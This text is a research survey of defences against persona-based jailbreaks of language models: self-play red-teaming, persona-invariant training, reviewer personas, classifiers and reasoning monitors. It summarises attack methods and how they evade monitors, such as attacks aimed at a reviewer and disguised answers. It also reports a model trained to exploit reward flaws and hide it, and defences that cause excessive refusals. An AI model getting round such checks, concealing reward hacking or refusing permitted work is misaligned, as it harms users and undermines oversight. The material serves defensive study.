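In self-play training, one model alternates between attacking and defending and learns from the results. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, Self-RedTeam, which first appeared in 2025.

In each round of Self-RedTeam, the model first plays an attacker, rewriting a harmful seed request to look more innocent or a harmless one to look suspicious. The same model then plays a defender and answers the rewritten prompt under different instructions. Both roles reason in writing first, but they have separate inputs, so neither has access to the other's reasoning. In the conversations that Bhardwaj and Poria had ChatGPT write, the attacker's secret plan was in the same text as the defender's lines, so those lines could depend on it.

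A classifier then decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal. Each round is scored twice, once for harm (h points) and once for refusing at the right time (f points):

| Outcome | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The reply is harmless | +h | −h |
| The reply is harmful | −h | +h |
| The defender refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one | +f | −f |
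| The defender answers a harmful prompt or refuses a harmless one | −f | +f |

This contest is zero-sum. The attacker also earns points for keeping harmful seeds harmful and harmless seeds harmless, and both roles earn points for using the right format. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmless, because a defender that faced only harmful prompts could win by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified game, the defender gives no unsafe replies if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. An unsafe reply earns the defender a negative reward and a refusal earns zero. The defender can always refuse, so its average reward at equilibrium can't be below zero. If some prompt still drew unsafe replies, the attacker would send only that prompt and push the average below zero, which contradicts the equilibrium. The guarantee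 covers only replies that the reward model scores as unsafe, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

The trained models resisted DAN prompts better and answered slightly more of the harmless requests in a test called XSTest, which contains innocent questions that sound dangerous:

| Model | DAN success before | DAN success after | Harmless answered before | Harmless answered after |
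|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 51.7% | 33.0% | 87.2% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.0% | 22.2% | 94.8% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21.7% | 10.6% | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0% | 23.9% | 92.4% | 94.9% |

On a harder test of harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks, the share these models answered fell by 1 to 5 percentage points. Those requests are probably closer to what a novelist might send.

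It's less clear that the evolving attacker helps against DAN. On Qwen2.5 14B, training the defender alone against fixed attacks reduced DAN's success rate to 12.2 per cent, while self-play reduced it to 4.0 per cent. But both methods made the model much worse at general conversation, so Liu and colleagues added ordinary helpful examples to the training. With those examples, the rates were 10.4 per cent for the defender alone and 10.6 per cent for self-play. Self-play kept its advantage on another set of disguised requests, with a rate of 37.2 per cent compared with 50.5 per cent for the defender alone. An evolving attacker may help less against old, fixed prompts.

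Attacks over several turns remained a problem. One automated method still succeeded against the trained 14B model 66 per cent of the time, down from 76 per cent. Self-play without the helpful examples took 44 to 48 per cent longer than training the defender alone, because the model also had to write the attacks.

### When both sides share weights

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, May 2026) raised two objections to this method. One is that reaching an equilibrium doesn't guarantee a useful model. An ideal defender, which refuses harmful prompts and answers the rest well, satisfies the theorem, but so does a defender that always refuses. A defender that always refuses scores zero on every prompt, and if the attacker sends only prompts on which no helpful reply could score higher, neither side has a reason to change.

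The critique is right about the theorem, but Self-RedTeam's actual rewards penalise refusing harmless prompts, and the trained models still answered most such prompts. The main text of Liu and colleagues' conference paper doesn't discuss the critique, so this penalty is the closest thing to a reply.

The other objection is that a model playing both sides can settle into agreeing with itself. Let r be the defender's reward, positive for a safe reply and negative for an unsafe one. In simplified form, the combined update to the shared weights is the average of

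r × (∇ log P(reply | prompt) − ∇ log P(prompt))

where ∇ gives the change in the weights that would most increase the quantity after it. When the defence holds, the update makes the safe reply more likely and the attacker's prompt less likely. When the attack succeeds, it makes the harmful reply less likely and the prompt more likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these changes collide, leaving a compromise in which the attacker no longer puts real pressure on the defender. A shop manager who invents the tricks used to test the staff has a similar problem, because neither the test nor the training will include a trick the manager never thought of.

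The derivation leaves out the instructions that tell the model which role it is playing. Persona jailbreaks show that a model can behave very differently under different instructions, so roles that share weights can interfere with each other but won't necessarily do so. Liu and colleagues also scale the learning signal separately for each role, which they found critical for learning from opposed rewards.

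La Malfa and colleagues' alternative freezes the model and trains two small sets of extra weights, called adapters, one for each role. They tested their attacker and Self-RedTeam's on 100 harmful requests against the original models, before this training. At 3 billion parameters, the attacker with its own adapter succeeded 35 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for Self-RedTeam's. At 7 billion, the rates were 24 and 9 per cent. This supports the claim that sharing weights weakens the attacker. Liu and colleagues found that self-play produced more varied attacks than training an attacker against a fixed defender, but a self-play attacker could still be weaker than one with its own weights.

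The evidence that sharing weights also weakens the defender is mixed. On the 3B model, DAN prompts succeeded 60 per cent of the time after Self-RedTeam and 32 per cent with separate adapters. On the 14B model, the rates were 47 and 45 per cent, and Self-RedTeam did better on five of the seven measures of resistance to harmful requests. Training with separate adapters also sometimes collapsed into nonsense, such as a string of exclamation marks.

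These rates can be compared only within the same paper. La Malfa and colleagues measured a DAN success rate of 65 per cent on the original Qwen2.5 14B, three times the rate Liu and colleagues found for the same model.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence in favour of sharing one model between both roles. Its system does this too, and replays past failures so that the model doesn't forget them. It reduced the success rate of DAN prompts on Qwen2.5 7B from 92.4 to 1.3 per cent, and that of DeepInception's nested stories from 38.6 to 2.1 per cent. Without the shared model, the DAN rate was 4.9 per cent.

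But the always-refuse problem applies more directly to this system. A judge scores each reply s from 1, for a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance, and the rewards are

attacker = (s − 1) / 4 and defender = (5 − s) / 4

All the seeds are harmful, so a defender that refuses everything gets the highest possible reward. The trained models refused about a quarter of the safe requests in one test. The other defences in the comparison refused 28 to 36 per cent, but the paper gives no rate for the original models, so it's unclear how many of these refusals the training caused. Some abilities also declined. For example, Llama 3 8B's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 84.5 to 75.3 per cent.

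### Making safety independent of the persona

Successful DAN prompts seem to weaken a model's refusal signal while leaving its harm signal in place. One response is to train the model so that a persona can change how it speaks but not whether it refuses. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, state this goal as

P(safe reply | persona, request) ≈ P(safe reply | request)

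for every persona and every harmful request. Their training penalises the difference between the model's replies with and without a persona. If q is the request, p the persona and y a possible reply, the penalty is

Σ P(y | q) × log [P(y | q) / P(y | p, q)]

summed over all replies. The penalty is large when the model would normally refuse but the persona makes that refusal unlikely. The training treats the replies without a persona as fixed, so the model can't reduce the penalty by becoming more harmful in both cases. It also uses pairs of safe and unsafe replies, along with ordinary helpful examples.

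The attacks come from a search that keeps the most successful personas and has another model, Qwen3-Max, alter and combine them. On one set of requests, the resulting personas raised the attacks' success rate on Qwen2.5 7B from 0 to 96 per cent. The attacker and defender are different models, so the objection about shared weights doesn't apply, even though Li and colleagues call the whole method self-play.

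The defence was tested against personas of a different kind from those in training. The averages below cover seven sets of harmful requests, including the DAN set. Self-evaluation means asking a model to judge whether text is harmful instead of continuing the conversation.

| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B, average | Qwen2.5 7B, DAN | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 47.5% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
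| Self-RedTeam | 34.0% | 28.4% | 20.7% | 29.1% |
| Self-evaluation | 21.7% | 15.9% | 8.0% | 13.5% |
| New training without the persona penalty | 9.9% | 18.3% | 7.2% | 22.4% |
| Full new training | 5.4% | 17.6% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Most of the improvement came from training on examples of persona jailbreaks, and the penalty contributed less. On the DAN set, self-evaluation did about as well as the full training.

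The training raised the average refusal rate for harmless requests from 5.4 to 9.1 per cent on Qwen and from 12.8 to 17.9 per cent on Llama. Scores for harmless role-play hardly changed, but that test doesn't show whether the models can still write a convincing villain. The goal itself is also debatable for some fiction, because a threatening letter to a real neighbour and one in a detective novel may have the same wording, and a model that ignored the story completely would treat them alike.

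### Fine-tuning on a safe role

In *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (October 2026), Pang, Hao and colleagues use role-play as the defence, training a model to be one particular character who is honest, kind and principled. Qwen3-Max answered personality and values questionnaires as this character, then responded to everyday scenarios that called for the same traits. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on these answers and a small number of refusals in the character's voice. For comparison, they trained other copies on ordinary conversations and plain refusals of the same harmful requests.

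These are the success rates for DAN prompts. The first four models had no chat training of their own, while the last two were finished chat models:

| Model | Before | Plain refusals | Safe role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.8% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 30.1% | 13.7% |
| LRC-4B | 70.3% | 59.7% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.7% | 26.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 61.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
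| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 7.2% | 1.3% | 7.2% |

The safe role helped most on models with no previous safety training. Plain refusals worked better against DAN on both chat models, which are more like the products people use. Pang and colleagues suggest that the new role has to displace a character the chat model already has.

The results also bear on the Waluigi effect, the idea that specifying a good character in more detail makes its opposite easier to elicit. Compared with plain refusals, the safe role lowered DAN's success rate on three models and raised it on the other three, so there's no consistent sign of the effect. This is only a rough test, since the two sets of training data also differed in other ways.

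Pang and colleagues also tried prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, usually an enthusiastic acceptance. This is relevant to two-role prompts because they can also make the start of a reply a poor guide to the rest. On Llama 3.1 8B, prefilled requests succeeded 43 per cent of the time after training on plain refusals and 17 per cent after training on the safe role. But on Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, the success rate rose from 23 per cent before any extra training to 29 per cent after training on the safe role.

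The training takes under five minutes on one graphics processor for a 4-billion-parameter model, but it makes the models overcautious. Models with the safe role fully answered only 36 to 66 per cent of the harmless XSTest requests. Most did better than the copies trained on plain refusals, but they would still frustrate many users.

### Refusing in character

Developers who rent a model usually can't retrain it, so *Stay in Character, Stay Safe* (Liao, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that adds advice and examples to the prompt. An attacker program tries to make a role-playing model break its safety rules or its character, and another program turns each failure into advice. When a user writes to the character, the system retrieves the relevant advice and examples.

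In one example, a user asks two characters for a poison. The villain mocks the request as boring, the musketeer calls poison a coward's weapon, and neither provides a recipe. Like the careless clerk who drops the discount code down a grating, these replies let the story continue without giving the user anything dangerous.

On GPT-5.2, the method raised a score for faithful role-play from 23 to 36 and the average refusal rate for jailbreaks from 80 to 84 per cent. Those jailbreaks hid requests in ciphers or computer code. The paper lists the persona jailbreak AIM among its attacks, but the main results don't include it, so they offer little evidence about two-role prompts. The extra text and the search for relevant advice add work to every reply.

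### A second persona as reviewer

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a second persona that reviews its replies. The main model replies as usual. The system then switches on an adapter and inserts a short instruction, and the same model, now with its "honest persona", reviews the reply and marks it as a pass or a fail before the user sees it. Because the adapter is off while the main model writes, it can't make the main model refuse more often.

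The honest persona was originally meant to uncover behaviour that a model hides. Dietz and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in a reward model and never to admit it. The honest persona judged 96 per cent of its replies correctly, compared with 72 per cent for an ordinary copy of Llama. The persona's reviews often mentioned the invented flaws, which an outside reader couldn't have known about.

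The researchers also tested the reviewer against jailbreaks, on Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B. The attacks included DAN and the newer Policy Puppetry, and an automated attacker helped search for effective prompts. An attack succeeded only if the main model wrote something harmful and the reviewer passed it. In 30 attempts aimed at the main model alone, the reviewer never failed. When the attacker targeted the reviewer directly, the attack succeeded after about four attempts on average.

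Thirty attempts are too few to establish a low failure rate. A reviewer that failed 9 per cent of the time would have about a 6 per cent chance of getting through all 30 without a failure. The paper also doesn't report how many of the attempts got harmful content out of the main model, and only those tested whether the reviewer could catch it.

The reviewer reads the whole conversation, so an attacker can include text meant for it. Most of the successful attacks used a role-play about hypnosis. When the reviewer's instructions included a sentence in which the reviewer notes that someone is jailbreaking it, Qwen withstood 50 attempts. Similar changes had no effect on Gemma, whose reviewer still failed after about four attempts.

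Reviewing every reply also takes time. A version that saves computation by reusing the main model's work was less accurate, judging 85 to 87 per cent of replies correctly in the hidden-behaviour test. The more accurate version wrongly failed about 5 per cent of clean replies in the same test. If that rate held in ordinary use, a service that blocked every failed reply would block about one harmless reply in 20.

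### Checking the content from outside

The shop could also run a simple program that searches every outgoing message for the discount code. The check is the same whichever clerk is speaking and whether or not the scene is a comedy. Safety classifiers apply the same idea to harmful content, but that has no fixed wording, so they have to classify messages by meaning.

Such a check has two advantages over the chat model. It produces a label instead of the next line of a script, so the character's personality doesn't determine what it should output. It can also judge the finished reply, where the information is equally usable whichever character gives it. For example, the grader in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) is instructed to assess how many relevant topics an answer covers, whether it shows technical understanding and whether it gives concrete steps, and to examine all of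 the text, including any inside nested tags. None of these criteria depends on a character's name or motives.

Li and colleagues' results for self-evaluation support the idea, since asking a model to judge text cut the success of persona attacks by more than half on both models. But the kind of check matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues compared several defences that don't retrain the model. These are success rates on Qwen2.5 7B for three attacks, including one that adds machine-generated gibberish to the request:

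| Defence | Gibberish | DAN | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 92.4% | 38.6% |
| Filter for unusual text | 14.5% | 85.6% | 32.4% |
| Reminder to behave responsibly | 79.2% | 12.4% | 8.5% |
| Several randomly altered copies of the prompt | 18.4% | 10.2% | 6.4% |

The filter works on gibberish because the text is improbable, but a role-play prompt is ordinary English. The altered copies worked against all three attacks, but the model's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75 to 60 per cent.

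A classifier that reads only the prompt can also miss a jailbreak, because the model hasn't written the harmful part yet. One that reads only the reply can miss a disguised answer. If the customer asks the careless clerk to name a fruit for each character of the code, the reply looks like a shopping list. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) therefore uses exchange classifiers, which judge each reply in the context of the conversation. This makes disguised answers easier to recognise, but it also means the classifier reads the attacker's story. Dietz and colleagues' reviewer shows how that can go wrong, and a REDA prompt would surround the harmful passage with sensible advice.

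The newer paper also describes a cascade, in which a classifier that needs more compute examines only the replies flagged by a lighter one. Suppose the first check uses 1 unit of compute per reply, the second uses 50, and the first flags 2 per cent of replies. The average is then 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 2 units per reply, instead of 50 for running the second check on everything. However, harmful replies that the first classifier misses never reach the second. A broad first check reduces this risk. *Constitutional Classifiers++* quotes OpenAI's description of its own first tier, which determines only "whether or not the content is related to biology". A biologist and a fictional villain discussing biology would both trigger it, and the later tiers would have to tell them apart.

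Even a classifier with a low false-alarm rate can block more harmless requests than harmful ones, because most requests are harmless. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 requests in a million are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would block 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports fewer false alarms than earlier work and concludes that its system is practical for commercial use, but lists better training data as a way to reduce false alarms further.

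Both Anthropic papers cover universal jailbreaks, a much wider category that can include two-role prompts. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its classifiers show how much protection checks outside the model can add, but they didn't measure role-play separately either.

### Monitoring the reasoning

A monitor can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This could help against role-play jailbreaks because some models write in their reasoning that a request is risky, then comply in character anyway. The monitor could then block the answer.

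If the model's reasoning accepts the role and plans a detailed harmful answer, the monitor can use that plan as evidence, even if the reasoning never questions the request. Meta's service may work this way. In the 23-model test, it blocked more jailbreak prompts when its model reasoned at length, but the researcher only suspected that it had a monitor.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out important factors in its answer. Dietz and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25 per cent of the time. The study wasn't about jailbreaks, but it's a reason not to rely on written reasoning alone.

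*Constitutional Classifiers++* also uses probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its words. A probe only measures the activations and can leave the reply unchanged, whereas limiting movement along the Assistant Axis changes the activations themselves. Since DAN prompts seem to leave the harm signal in place, a probe for harm might catch them even when the model doesn't refuse. The probe might do worse against requests disguised as code, which weaken that signal too.

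Checking the model's reasoning before it answers takes extra computation, but it can avoid generating an answer that the service would block anyway. Checking the full answer before showing it delays the reply for every user, while checking it as it appears may let a user see the first part of something harmful.

### Refused fiction and security work

When Yi and colleagues had language models play villains, those with strong safety training did particularly badly. The models had most trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, often replacing subtle malice with crude aggression. A con artist who shouts at the victims is less useful to a novelist, but refusal rates don't measure this loss. The study compared different models, so safety training may not be the only cause.

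The usual tests for excessive caution count refusals, so they can miss this loss. They can still reveal a defence that refuses almost everything. Liu and colleagues tested a rival training method that nearly eliminated harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B, but the model then answered only 0.4 per cent of harmless XSTest requests, down from 92.4 per cent.

Legitimate security work is harder to protect from refusals than most fiction, because a story can usually do without a working exploit, while someone repairing a program may need the same details an attacker wants. The training papers measure general programming or reasoning, and none reports how often the defended model refuses legitimate security work. A model could score as well as before on a programming test and still refuse to explain a vulnerability to the person responsible for fixing it.

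A better test would pair requests that share the same characters and plot, where only one scene needs a dangerous detail. A well-defended model should write both scenes and leave that detail out. Attack success rates measure only whether the model gives the detail, so a model that refused to write either scene would get a perfect score.
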